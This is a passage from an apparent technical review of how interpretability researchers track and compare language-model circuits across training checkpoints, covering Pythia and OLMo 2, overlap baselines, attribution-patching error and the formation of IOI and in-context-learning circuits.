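The replacement values outside the circuit also need to be of the same kind at every checkpoint. Tigges and colleagues use values from the changed prompt, while other studies use zeros or averages. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, warns that this choice can even change which discovery method looks best. The discovery method also affects which circuit is found. When Li and Subramani applied two gradient-based methods to the same tasks, the resulting circuits had an average Jaccard similarity of only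 0.23.

The cap on circuit size, such as Tigges and colleagues' 5% of edges, has to stay fixed across checkpoints. If no circuit under the cap reaches the target, that checkpoint should be recorded as "none found". Recording the largest circuit instead would produce a flat line at the cap that looks like a stable circuit.

A fixed faithfulness target lets the circuit's size vary between checkpoints, and size affects Jaccard similarity. Keeping the same number of edges at every checkpoint and plotting faithfulness avoids this, so it is a good second analysis. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) uses no cutoff. It keeps a score for every edge and compares two sets of scores by rank correlation, which measures how similarly they order the edges. But most edges hardly matter, so the correlation mostly reflects the order of unimportant ones. Hanna and colleagues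 raise this objection to rank correlations over all edges, and compare only the highest-ranked edges instead.

### Checkpoints where the model can't yet do the task

Edge attribution patching scores every edge even in an untrained model, and the search will often return a circuit. But if the model responds the same way to the clean and corrupted prompts, there is no behaviour for the circuit to explain.

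At early checkpoints, the faithfulness formula can divide by a very small number. Suppose a checkpoint has a logit difference of 0.10 on the original prompts and 0.05 on the changed ones. A circuit with a logit difference of 0.09 has a faithfulness of 80% and passes. At 0.06 it would score 20%, and at 0.12 it would score 140%. Differences of 0.03 could easily be noise, so a circuit's size and members at this stage depend mostly on chance. A search that tests many sizes may also find one that passes by luck. Li and Subramani had a related problem with accuracy in OLMo-2-1B. The model was near chance on their tasks for most of training, so they found the effect of removing a circuit hard to interpret.

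A rule chosen in advance can determine the checkpoint at which circuit discovery begins. With 70 prompt pairs, if the gap between the original and changed logit differences has a standard deviation of 2 across pairs, the average gap has a standard error of 2/√70, or 0.24. Requiring an average gap of at least 1 would then exclude most checkpoints where the gap is only noise. The rule should apply to the gap and not just to performance on the original prompts, because a model can give "Mary" a higher logit for reasons unrelated to who gave the drink.

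Before that point, raw measurements are more useful than circuits. The researcher can score the heads that later join the circuit and plot their path effects in logits, without dividing by a total. A head whose direct effect on the output grows from 0.00 to 0.05 to 0.30 over three checkpoints is probably starting to form, even if the model doesn't yet reliably predict the right name.

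## Telling a changed circuit from noise in the discovery method

Suppose edge attribution patching finds 400 edges at one checkpoint and 400 at a later one, and the two sets have a Jaccard similarity of 0.4. The circuit may have changed during training, but running the method twice on the earlier checkpoint, with different prompts, might also give 0.4. The similarity between checkpoints is not evidence of a change without the similarity between repeated runs on the same checkpoint to compare it to.

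### How much circuits vary in a finished model

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation for EAP-IG in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Their main test used 100 prompt sets made by bootstrap resampling, which draws prompts at random from one original set, with repeats allowed. They found a circuit with each set and compared the circuits in pairs. They also tried new datasets and paraphrased prompts. The weights never changed, so a perfectly stable method would score 1.

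| Model and task | Resampled | New datasets | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, greater-than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| GPT-2 small, subject-verb agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Average, all models and tasks | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

GPT-2 small's circuit for subject-verb agreement usually had only one edge, which makes the perfect score on that task less impressive. Without that task, the average for resampled prompts falls to 0.50.

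However, some of the least stable circuits also reproduced the full model's answers poorly. In the resampling test on IOI, the Llama-3.2-1B circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% in the test with new datasets. Bootstrap samples and new samples of the same size should vary by about the same amount, so something else probably differed between the two tests. The average of 0.56 may well be too pessimistic for a study that keeps only faithful circuits.

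In another experiment, on the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues varied the prompts, scoring method, averaging, replacement values and pruning all at once. The resulting 330 circuits used only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges. About half of the 464 appeared in at least 10% of the circuits, and 94 appeared in at least 30%. The paper reports that seven edges appeared in over 80% of circuits, but its list of frequencies has only four above 80% and seven above 70%. The circuits therefore all fell within the same 1.4% of the graph but usually differed in which of those edges they included. A study that fixes its settings should see less variation.

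Part of the variation comes from the model itself. When the researchers patched edges exactly, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With plain edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the standard error is 12% of the mean with 70 prompts and 3% with 1,000. Edges whose scores are within that margin of the cutoff can easily drop in and out of the circuit.

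More prompts don't help if the prompt sets differ in wording. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups according to the prompt's template, with almost no overlap between the groups. The template also affected the circuits found in Pythia-160M and on the IOI task. These results are compatible with the high scores for paraphrased prompts if each paraphrased set contained a similar mix of wordings. For tracking, the safest choice is to use the same proportion of each template at every checkpoint, or to find a separate circuit for each template.

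Better scoring can reduce the noise a little. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient. Wu and colleagues use conductance, which multiplies the change during each step by the gradient at that step and adds the results. Suppose an activation rises by 1.8 in the first of two steps and by 0.2 in the second, and the gradients are 1 and 0. EAP-IG gives 2.0 × 0.5 = 1.0, while conductance gives 1.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.8. Across prompt sets, circuits based on conductance overlapped about as much as EAP-IG circuits or more, and they were similarly faithful.

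*Beyond Patching* removes a different source of variation by not using changed prompts. It averages the gradients over five paraphrases of each prompt, finds the directions these averages share, and ranks heads by how much they contribute to those directions. The rankings were about as good as EAP-IG's in GPT-2 small, but the evidence that they are more consistent is indirect. On IOI, gradients differed 0.57 times as much between paraphrases of one prompt as between different prompts. This ratio could also be low because gradients vary widely between different prompts, which would make the circuit depend more on the choice of prompts. The method therefore needs the same resampling test as the others.

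### Different edges, same mechanism

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether circuits with different edges also work differently. Five fully trained Pythia models had to copy a token from earlier in a sequence of random words. The researchers grouped the words into four bands by how common they were in the training data, and added a control with a natural mix. For each model and condition, they ran ACDC on three separate draws of prompts, which gave 75 circuits.

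| Model | Edges kept | Jaccard, same band | Jaccard, different bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 30.9% | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160m | 12.3% | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410m | 4.4% | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1b | 9.1% | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 2.8% | 0.385 | 0.366 |

In Pythia-1.4b, circuits for different word-frequency bands had an overlap of 0.366, and two circuits for the same band overlapped only slightly more. The 0.366 is therefore not good evidence that the model copies rare and common words differently. It would have looked like good evidence with only one circuit per band, because there would have been no same-band overlap to compare it with.

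Raw similarities from different models aren't directly comparable either. Two random circuits that each keep a share *p* of the edges have a similarity of about *p*/(2 − *p*), which is 0.18 for Pythia-70m and 0.014 for Pythia-1.4b.

The circuits were much more alike in function than in their edges. On prompts from another draw of the same band, a circuit's average accuracy was 99% to 102% of its accuracy on its own draw. This held even in Pythia-1.4b, where only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three draws. Edges found in only one band also raised accuracy on the other bands, by 81% to 97% of the amount they raised it on their own.

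To check that the tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The model had to copy from the prompt when given one cue and use a memorized table when given another. Ablation in six models confirmed that the rules relied on different components. Similarity was 0.789 between circuits for the same rule and 0.211 between circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

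The study shows that low overlap between circuits isn't enough to establish a new mechanism. It varied the input and not the amount of training, so it doesn't show that circuits at different checkpoints are usually equivalent. If a circuit test preserves every outgoing edge from a chosen component, including those the search rejected, accuracy can rise by 22 to 85 percentage points. Two incomplete circuits could then both look adequate, so a comparison should preserve only the chosen edges.

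Different edges sometimes do reflect a difference in function. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants of the same task. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuits for two variants of an entity-binding task had a similarity of 0.46. On the second variant, its own circuit had a faithfulness of 93%, but the first variant's circuit reached only 39%. On the first variant, the second variant's circuit fell 12 percentage points short of the first's own circuit, about twice the noise measured by bootstrap resampling. Pythia-1.4b's circuits transferred almost perfectly despite a lower similarity of 0.385, so overlap alone can't show whether different edges reflect a difference in function.

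### Errors that resampling doesn't reveal

Resampling measures random variation, but an estimate can also be wrong in the same direction on every set of prompts. To measure such errors, Zhang and Wang compared attribution patching with actual patching, one component at a time. For the five components with the largest true effects, they expressed the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects.

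| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Pythia-410M, greater-than | 35.7% | 25.6% | 21.5% | 24.6% |

Attribution patching keeps only the first term of the true effect. The second term allows for the gradient itself changing as the component's output changes by δ:

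true effect = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the component's output. For MLP neurons, the curvature of the whole network differed from the neuron's own curvature by a factor of 2 to 66, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Most of the error therefore comes from how later layers respond to the change, and a correction based only on the component itself doesn't work.

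The second term takes one extra backward pass to compute. If the first term is −1.2 and the second is −0.4, the corrected estimate is −1.6. The reliability score is the size of the second term relative to the first, here 0.33. In Pythia-410M, flagging estimates that scored above 0.3 caught 89% of those that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much.

The one-step correction made the results for IOI in Pythia-410M much worse because the change was too large for a single step. Splitting the change into five steps fixed this but required ten backward passes per component and prompt. An automatic sweep over Pythia checkpoints shouldn't rely on the one-step version.

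Such errors can move a head across the cutoff. In GPT-2 small, attribution patching ranked L4H11 27th on IOI, although actual patching ranked it 7th. The correction raised it to 12th. (Zhang and Wang call L4H11 a duplicate-token head, but in the original IOI circuit it is a previous-token head.)

Error in a head's score could easily produce a false change during training. If the error grows as attention sharpens, the head can drop out of the circuit on every set of prompts, and resampling would make the change look well supported. Actually patching the components that enter or leave the circuit would expose the error, and doing this at two checkpoints takes little computation.

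### Measuring the baseline at each checkpoint

A comparison of two checkpoints can include its own baseline:

1. Generate four separate sets of prompts for each checkpoint, with the same mix of templates.
2. Find a circuit with each set, using the same settings and the same number of edges.
3. Compare the four circuits from each checkpoint with one another. The six similarities give the within-checkpoint overlap.
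4. Compare every circuit from one checkpoint with every circuit from the other. The 16 similarities give the between-checkpoint overlap.
5. Count a change only if the between-checkpoint overlap is clearly below the within-checkpoint overlap at both checkpoints.

Wu and colleagues used the first three steps on finished models, with 1,000 prompts per set. Separate sets suit this comparison better than bootstrap samples, because the bootstrap samples at one checkpoint all share the quirks of a single original set. This makes the circuits within a checkpoint look too similar and the baseline too high.

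The invented averages below are for circuits of 400 edges at four successive checkpoints.

| Checkpoints | Within first | Within second | Between | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.59 | No evidence of change |
| B and C | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.41 | The selected edges changed |
| C and D | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.40 | Unclear, because D is noisy |

At a similarity of 0.61, two circuits of this size share about 303 edges, and at 0.41 they share about 233, so about 70 more edges differ between B and C than noise would explain. A reader who looked only at the between-checkpoint column would also report a change from C to D, but the circuits at D differ from one another just as much as they differ from those at C.

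A permutation test checks whether a gap could be due to chance. There are 35 ways to split the eight circuits from B and C into two groups of four. If the real grouping has the largest gap, the *p*-value is 1/35, or about 0.03. With three sets per checkpoint there are only ten groupings, so the *p*-value can't go below 0.1. The test has to shuffle whole circuits rather than individual similarities, because similarities that share a circuit are not independent.

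Pythia has 153 pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, so testing each pair at a threshold of 1/35 would produce about four false alarms over a full run. Repeating the test with new prompts wherever it finds a change would remove most of these false alarms.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its similarity averages above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Tracking can work with a lower baseline because the sign of change is a drop in similarity, but similarity can't drop far from a baseline of 0.38.

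Comparing only neighbouring checkpoints can miss slow drift. If a circuit replaces 20 of its 400 edges at each checkpoint, neighbouring circuits have a similarity of 0.90, but after 20 checkpoints none of the original edges may be left. Also comparing each checkpoint with a fixed early one can reveal this drift.

Once the edges have clearly changed, running B's edges with C's weights can show whether the change matters. This transfer test also needs a baseline: the spread in faithfulness among C's own circuits on prompts that none of the searches used. If the faithfulness of B's edges is well below that spread, the model has probably changed how it does the task.

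When circuits found at the same checkpoint disagree, keeping the edges that appear in most of them gives a better summary than keeping only the edges they all share. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' results for Pythia-1.4b, edges common to all five conditions kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, while edges found in at least three conditions recovered nearly all of it.

This repetition takes computation. Their extraction pipeline took about 736 GPU-hours for five finished models, largely because ACDC tests edges one at a time. With EAP-IG, four prompt sets take four times as long as one, so it makes sense to measure the baseline at a few checkpoints spread over training first, then around suspected changes.

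### Weighted overlap and smoothing

Ordinary Jaccard similarity counts a weak edge near the cutoff as much as the strongest edge in the circuit. A weighted version uses the absolute scores:

weighted similarity = sum of the smaller score for each edge / sum of the larger score for each edge

In this invented example, each circuit keeps its top four edges, with scores in bold.

| Edge | First checkpoint | Second checkpoint |
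|---|---|---|
| a | **5.0** | **4.8** |
| b | **3.0** | **3.1** |
| c | **0.4** | 0.2 |
| d | **0.3** | 0.2 |
| e | 0.2 | **0.4** |
| f | 0.2 | **0.3** |

The circuits share two of six edges, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.33. Their weighted similarity is 8.6/9.5, or 0.91, because the edges that entered or left the circuit were all weak. Dividing each checkpoint's scores by their total before comparing them keeps an overall rise in scores from looking like a change in the circuit. Without this step, if every score doubled, the weighted similarity would be 0.5.

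This measure depends mainly on the strongest edges, unlike the rank correlation that Sun uses. That makes it steadier, but it can hide a new mechanism whose edges are still weak. Errors in the attribution scores also affect it. Plotting both versions, each with its own within-checkpoint baseline, shows whether a change involves strong edges or only those near the cutoff.

Averaging over neighbouring checkpoints also reduces noise. Tigges and colleagues smoothed their Jaccard curves with an exponentially weighted average and a decay of 0.5. In a common form of this method, each smoothed value is half the current value plus half the previous smoothed one.

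Smoothing can hide a brief change. Suppose the similarity between neighbouring checkpoints is 0.60, 0.60, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.60, and anything below 0.45 counts as a change. The smoothed values are 0.60, 0.60, 0.48, 0.54 and 0.57, which never cross the threshold.

Smoothing also makes a sudden change look gradual. If similarity to the final circuit jumps from 0.20 to 0.60 at one checkpoint, the smoothed curve goes through 0.40, 0.50 and 0.55. At Pythia's usual spacing, a jump within a single 2-billion-token interval would seem to take more than 6 billion tokens. Averaging over more sets of prompts at each checkpoint reduces noise without this problem. If a study smooths its curves for display, it should date changes from the raw values.

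### Changes inside a head or an MLP layer

Most circuit graphs treat each head and each MLP layer as a single unit, so they can't show changes inside a head or layer. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tracked a set of individual neurons in Pythia-1B that accounted for half of a causal effect. Over six checkpoints, the set shrank from 555 neurons to 83, 42 and 21, then grew to 41 and ended at 31. A graph with one node per MLP layer could have had the same few nodes at every checkpoint.

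The first two sets have a Jaccard similarity of only 0.12, but 70 of the 83 neurons in the second set were already in the first, so the model mostly narrowed an existing set. Reporting the share of the smaller set that is also in the larger one distinguishes narrowing from replacement.

A head can also keep the same edges but begin to carry different information along them. Bayat Makou and colleagues note from earlier work that even in a finished model, the same head can carry quite different signals on different IOI templates.

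One response is to compare features, which are patterns of activation that often have a recognizable meaning. A crosscoder is a separate network that learns a single list of features for the activations of several models or checkpoints. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints, including Pythia at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. It then divided each feature's effect on a task among the checkpoints. One feature, which responded to the ending "-ists", as in "capitalists", had shares of 0.45, 0.41 and 0.14, so it mattered much less at the last checkpoint. Because the shares always add up to one, a feature that hardly matters at any checkpoint can look important at one of them unless the absolute effects are reported too.

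Getting this detail takes a lot of compute because each comparison needs its own crosscoder, and comparing every pair of neighbouring Pythia checkpoints would take 153. Crosscoders also lose some information. Replacing the model's activations with the reconstructed ones usually raised the loss by less than 0.2, but by about 0.35 when the checkpoints were far apart in training. An increase of 0.35 nats lowers the typical probability of the right token by about 30%. Crosscoders trained on distant checkpoints also had more features that never became active.

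A crosscoder trained from another random seed may find different features, so this method needs a baseline too. Training two or three crosscoders on the same pair of checkpoints would show which differences recur. For now, the compute required limits feature-level comparison to a few checkpoints, which researchers will usually choose based on head-level results, so a change that happens entirely inside heads and MLP layers could go unnoticed.

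## Circuits tracked through the training of Pythia and OLMo-2

Tigges and colleagues did the first large study of how whole task circuits change while a language model trains. They ran EAP-IG at all 154 checkpoints of the Pythia models from 70M to 2.8B, and tested task performance in models up to 12B. They concluded that heads join and leave a circuit, but its algorithm stays the same once it has formed. Two studies from 2026 add evidence from OLMo 2, whose models trained on more than ten times as much text as Pythia and finished with a short stage on curated data.

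### Four tasks in Pythia

| Task | Prompt | Right answer | Change to the prompt | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | Mary | The second "John" becomes "Mary" | 70 |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | he | A woman's name replaces "Paul" | 70 |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | 33 or later | 1732 becomes 1701 | 200 |
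| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | are | "keys" becomes "key" | 200 |

All the models except Pythia-70m, which never learned IOI, ended at about the same level on each task. Beyond a certain size, larger models didn't learn faster. On IOI, the models from 410M to 2.8B learned fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models followed roughly the same curve as Pythia-160m.

Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn the most commonly useful skills first, which would produce similar timing because every Pythia model trained on the same text. The models also share a batch size and a context length, the only two settings in the formula for when induction heads form. Under either explanation, the timing would result from how Pythia was trained and might not carry over to other model families.

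The evidence on timing comes from one run per size. Baherwani and colleagues used ten runs per size and found that the same ability can appear at quite different times in different runs, and that larger models acquire abilities earlier on average. Matching curves from one run of each size are therefore weak evidence that size has no effect.

### The heads in the IOI and greater-than circuits

Pythia's IOI circuit has the same three main steps as the one in GPT-2 small. Induction and duplicate-token heads signal that "John" has appeared before, S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) steer the name movers away from "John", and the name movers copy "Mary". Pythia-160m doesn't use duplicate-token heads in the first step, but the larger models do.

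The main difference is in the last step. GPT-2 small has negative name movers, which work against the right name, as *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) also describes. In Pythia, Tigges and colleagues found that copy-suppression heads help instead, by lowering the logit of "John". These heads suppress the most repeated of the words that already have a high probability. Both names are likely by the time the signal reaches these heads, so they suppress "John", which is the repeated name and the wrong answer.

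To identify copy-suppression heads, the researchers remove everything a head does except copy suppression and measure how far the model's output moves, using KL divergence:

copy-suppression score = 1 − (divergence with only copy suppression kept / divergence with the head mean-ablated)

If mean-ablating a head produces a divergence of 0.10 and keeping its copy suppression reduces this to 0.03, the score is 70%.

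The greater-than circuit uses induction heads and successor heads. A successor head raises the logit of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday" or "12" after "11". Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found in *Successor Heads* that one head in Pythia-1.4B had eight times the successor score of any other. Tigges and colleagues rebuilt the score because the original code wasn't public. They pass the embedding of each number, day or month through the first MLP and then through the head's OV matrix. The score is the share of items for which the correct successor gets a higher logit than every other item in their test set.

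### When the heads emerged

To date each type of head, Tigges and colleagues scored the heads in the circuit at every checkpoint and added up the scores.

| Head type | When it emerged | Change in task performance |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | Soon after 2B tokens in most models | Greater-than improved immediately afterwards |
| Successor | At about the same time | Greater-than improved over the same period |
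| Name-mover | Between 2B and 8B tokens | IOI improved at the same time or just afterwards |
| Copy-suppression | Over the same period as name movers, but at varying speeds | IOI improved over the same period |

The match in timing, together with what was already known about these heads, is decent evidence that the heads account for the improvement. But the totals include only heads that EAP-IG had placed in the circuit, and a circuit isn't meaningful until the model starts to do the task. A head could have the right behaviour for some time before EAP-IG places it in the circuit, and the totals would still rise together with performance. Scoring every head in the model would show whether this happened.

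Successor behaviour later declined, but greater-than performance did not. Tigges and colleagues suggest that fewer heads might perform the task but have a larger effect on the logits. This is possible because the successor score measures how often the right item ranks first, not how strongly the head writes it.

### Heads that lost their roles in Pythia-160m

In Pythia-160m, Tigges and colleagues followed up to five of the top heads of each type and found two clear changes. L4H6 copied names only between about 4 and 30 billion tokens. L5H9, the main successor head, lost that behaviour towards the end of training, just as L11H0 became a stronger successor head. Task performance stayed roughly level through both changes.

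The second case looks like a handover, but the scores alone can't establish one. Like the copy score, the successor score is computed by giving every head an early-layer input, which isn't what a head in layer 11 normally receives. Ablating L5H9 and L11H0 on the greater-than task before and after the change would show whether L11H0 took over. If it did, ablating L5H9 should hurt performance less after the change than before, and ablating L11H0 should hurt it more.

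Tigges and colleagues think it plausible that self-repair helps keep performance stable, but they don't commit to a mechanism. Self-repair in ablation experiments happens within one forward pass, with the weights fixed. Between two checkpoints the weights change, so training could also strengthen one head as another weakens. An ablation at a single checkpoint can't distinguish these two kinds of compensation.

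### Three ratios that stayed level

To test whether the algorithm changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues tracked the path-importance ratio for each step of the IOI circuit.

| Senders | Receivers | Typical share |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers and copy-suppression heads | Output | Above 70% |
| S-inhibition heads | Name movers | Generally above 50% |
| Induction and duplicate-token heads | S-inhibition heads | Generally above 50% |

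They measured the ratios in models from 160M to 2.8B, starting once every head type had appeared in the circuit. The ratios stayed fairly level in all the models, and none shifted dramatically when individual heads changed roles. So in Pythia-160m, the output still depended mostly on name movers and copy-suppression heads after L4H6 had stopped copying names.

This is good evidence for the limited claim that Pythia's IOI circuit, once formed, kept relying on the same types of head in the same order. It also rules out the possibility that a new, unrecognized type of head took over a large part of any step, because that step's ratio would have fallen.

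### Changes in the circuit's members and size

The circuits' membership was less stable. Tigges and colleagues compared the heads and MLPs in each circuit with those at earlier checkpoints, and found higher overlap and fewer sharp changes in larger models. The pronoun circuit still changed considerably late in training. Overlap with the final circuit rose over time but fluctuated between checkpoints. When they compared edges weighted by score instead, overlap changed more smoothly, which suggests that many of the fluctuations came from weak connections.

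Part of the extra stability in larger models may come from their larger circuits, because the same number of changes lowers the Jaccard similarity less in a larger circuit. Replacing two members gives a similarity of 8/12, or 0.67, for a 10-member circuit and 98/102, or 0.96, for a 100-member circuit. The study also did not measure how much two circuits found at the same checkpoint would differ, so some of the fluctuation could be noise in the search.

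Average circuit size rose with model size across the six Pythia models from 70M to 2.8B, with correlations of 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for both IOI and subject-verb agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. With only six points, a correlation of 0.72 has a *p*-value of about 0.11 and one of 0.6 has a *p*-value of about 0.2, so only the greater-than result is clear on its own. Some increase is expected anyway, because Pythia-2.8B has 1,056 heads and MLP blocks that could be part of a circuit, while Pythia-70m has 54. During training, circuit size sometimes stayed steady and sometimes fluctuated a lot, and the researchers found no pattern.

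High overlap between checkpoints can also come from components that the model uses for almost everything. Li and Subramani found this problem in five finished models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Their EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.56, and ablating another task's circuit harmed a task almost as much as ablating its own. One could check for this in Pythia by measuring the overlap between the IOI and greater-than circuits at one checkpoint. If it is nearly as high as the overlap between IOI circuits at two checkpoints, we can learn little about IOI in particular from the stability.

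### Changes that the ratios could miss

An algorithm can change without affecting the ratios. Suppose S-inhibition heads account for 60% of the effect on the name movers at two checkpoints, but most of that effect comes from information about where "John" appeared at the first checkpoint and from the name itself at the second. The ratio is the same even though the model has gone from avoiding a position to avoiding a word. S-inhibition heads in Pythia carry both kinds of information, so measuring each separately would be a stricter test.

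The unclassified heads could also change without changing the ratios. When a ratio is 55%, the other 45% comes from heads that fit none of the expected types, and these could all be different at the next checkpoint. The above-average rule for labelling heads in the circuit's first step is also loose, because most heads score near zero on such tests.

Tigges and colleagues ran this analysis throughout training only for IOI. They checked the greater-than circuit briefly, and they describe the circuits for the other two tasks as mostly MLPs, with little attention-head activity. The claim that algorithms are stable is therefore based on a single task with a well-known solution. They acknowledge that harder tasks, which allow more solutions, could behave differently, and that their models all come from one family and share an architecture and training setup.

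*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, a later study of subject-verb agreement, gives the claim some support on a second task. It used prompts such as "The key to the cabinet" and counted a model as correct only if it chose the right verb for both the singular and the plural version. Pythia-1B scored 99.0% at step 2,000 and 94.8% at the end of training. Between those points, a third attention head replaced the two that had carried the subject's number to the verb's position. Many of the same neurons stayed important, but their signal began to pass through the new head. By the end, 18 neurons and that one head carried most of the signal. The heads that carry number also often changed during training in ten runs of Pythia-410M.

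At a coarse level, the algorithm for agreement stayed the same: detect the subject's number, move it to the verb's position and choose the verb. This stability is partly a consequence of the architecture, because the middle step requires attention, the only part of a transformer that can move information between positions. Whether the algorithm was stable in a more interesting sense depends on how important one considers the shift from hundreds of neurons and two heads to a few dozen neurons and one head.

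### An early stage when IOI ran backwards

The ratios begin only after the whole IOI circuit has formed, so they leave out an earlier stage when the model preferred the wrong name. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, measured how often Pythia gives the right name a higher logit than the repeated one. In Pythia-160m, this accuracy fell to 32% at step 2,000 (about 4 billion tokens), then rose to nearly 100%. The model's general prediction error kept falling while accuracy dropped. Accuracy also fell below 50% in the 410M and 1B models and in nine other 160M runs.

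This fits the observation by Tigges and colleagues that performance rarely falls once a model begins to learn a task, because the dip comes first. But it does show that the same information can have opposite effects at different stages of training. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual stream at the second "John" with its value from a prompt with a different name there:

| Pythia-160m | Logit difference, intact | After replacement |
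|---|---|---|
| Step 2,000 | −0.75 | +0.20 |
| End of training | +3.79 | −0.33 |

Early in training, the information at the second "John" made the model's answers worse, but by the end the model needed it to answer correctly. Replacing that information with a random vector of the same length had almost the same effects as inserting a new name, so the effects came from removing the original information.

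The wrong preference came partly from heads that copied the repeated name. Dahiya and Blondin selected a set of heads using one group of prompts, then replaced those heads' outputs with an average on other prompts. This raised the logit difference by 0.80 in Pythia-160m, 0.29 in the 410M model and 0.38 in the 1B model. They also changed the name that these heads read at the first "John", and the heads' contribution moved towards the substituted name.

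The early model did not yet suppress the repeated name. At step 2,000, the head in Pythia-160m that would later lower that name's logit put less than 1% of its attention on the second "John". Copying the corresponding head's final weights into the early checkpoint recovered 35% to 68% of the total improvement across the three models.

L4H6 began to score as a name mover at about the same time as this low point. The copy score ignores which name a head attends to, so a head could score high at this stage while making the answer worse. L4H6 may have been one of the harmful copiers, which would be worth checking.

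### Circuit reuse and necessity in OLMo 2 1B

Li and Subramani studied ten checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B. Eight came from the main training stage, which covered about 4 trillion tokens. The other two came after separate versions of the final stage, called an anneal, in which the model trains on about 51 billion tokens of curated data while the learning rate falls. They used EAP-IG on six tasks, including IOI, addition and multiple-choice questions, with 500 examples per task.

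For each prompt, they took the top 10% of the model's 272 heads and MLP blocks, about 27, as the circuit. Their reuse score is the share of these components that also appear in the circuits of at least 95% of the other prompts. For example, if 13 of the 27 do, reuse is 48%.

Reuse was between 44% and 67% during the first 32 billion tokens, then fell on every task, mostly between 76 and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main stage, reuse was 19% to 26% on IOI and lower on the other tasks. The anneals lowered it to 7% on IOI but raised it to about 30% on a multiple-choice task about colours.

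This score compares prompts at one checkpoint, so its fall means that the model had come to use different components for different prompts of the same task. It doesn't show that the circuit at 399 billion tokens had different members from the one at 32 billion. High reuse early in training may not mean much, because the model was near chance on most of the tasks and the search could easily return the same general-purpose components for every prompt.

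The result for IOI is more striking. Li and Subramani zeroed the shared components and compared the damage with that from zeroing a random set of the same size and mix:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

For components in the top 30% for nearly all prompts, necessity on IOI was between 50% and 70% from 9 billion tokens to the end of the main stage. It fell to between 9% and 13% after the anneals. The drop appeared in both versions, although the anneal is only about 1% of the model's training.

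There are at least three possible explanations:

- **A smaller shared set.** If prompts have fewer components in common after the anneal, the test removes fewer of them. The drop in IOI reuse to 7% makes this likely.
- **A more fragile model.** Suppose normal accuracy is 100% and removing the circuit always leaves 5%. If removing random components leaves 65% before the anneal and 15% after it, necessity falls from 60% to 10% even though the circuit matters just as much. Li and Subramani warn that this model is sensitive to random removals.
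- **A different mechanism.** The model may have started to solve IOI in another way, or spread the same method over more heads.

Plotting the two accuracies separately, along with the number of components removed, would separate the first two explanations from the third.

Even if the change were real, its cause would be uncertain, because the data and the learning rate changed together. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu studied a model whose training text switched from FineWeb to OpenWebText, a similar web corpus. All five of its induction heads kept their attention patterns, so changing the text doesn't always reorganize heads. But the two corpora resemble each other much more than ordinary web text resembles Ai2's curated mix, and stable attention patterns don't guarantee a stable task circuit. Running the final stage once with the original text and once with a constant learning rate would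 help separate the two causes.

### The order in which an in-context learning circuit forms

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how models learn made-up labels from examples in a prompt. Each prompt has four sentences, for instance two about food and two about films or books, each with a label such as "foo" or "bar". The model then has to label a fifth sentence. In one version, both food sentences have the label "foo". In the other, all four labels are different, so the model can't get the answer from a repeated label.

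They worked out the circuit in Qwen3-4B, a fully trained model. Heads in the middle layers write each sentence's category into the residual stream at its label. Reader heads in later layers attend to labels whose category matches that of the new sentence and copy them. If no label has appeared twice, the reader heads mostly attend to the start of the prompt, and the model tends not to output a label.

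They then tested for these behaviours at six checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B and five of OLMo 2 7B:

| Behaviour | OLMo 2 1B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Copies a repeated label | By 21B tokens | By 42B |
| Withholds a label when none repeats | Between 315B and 839B | By 42B |
| Finds the right label by category | Never | By 630B |

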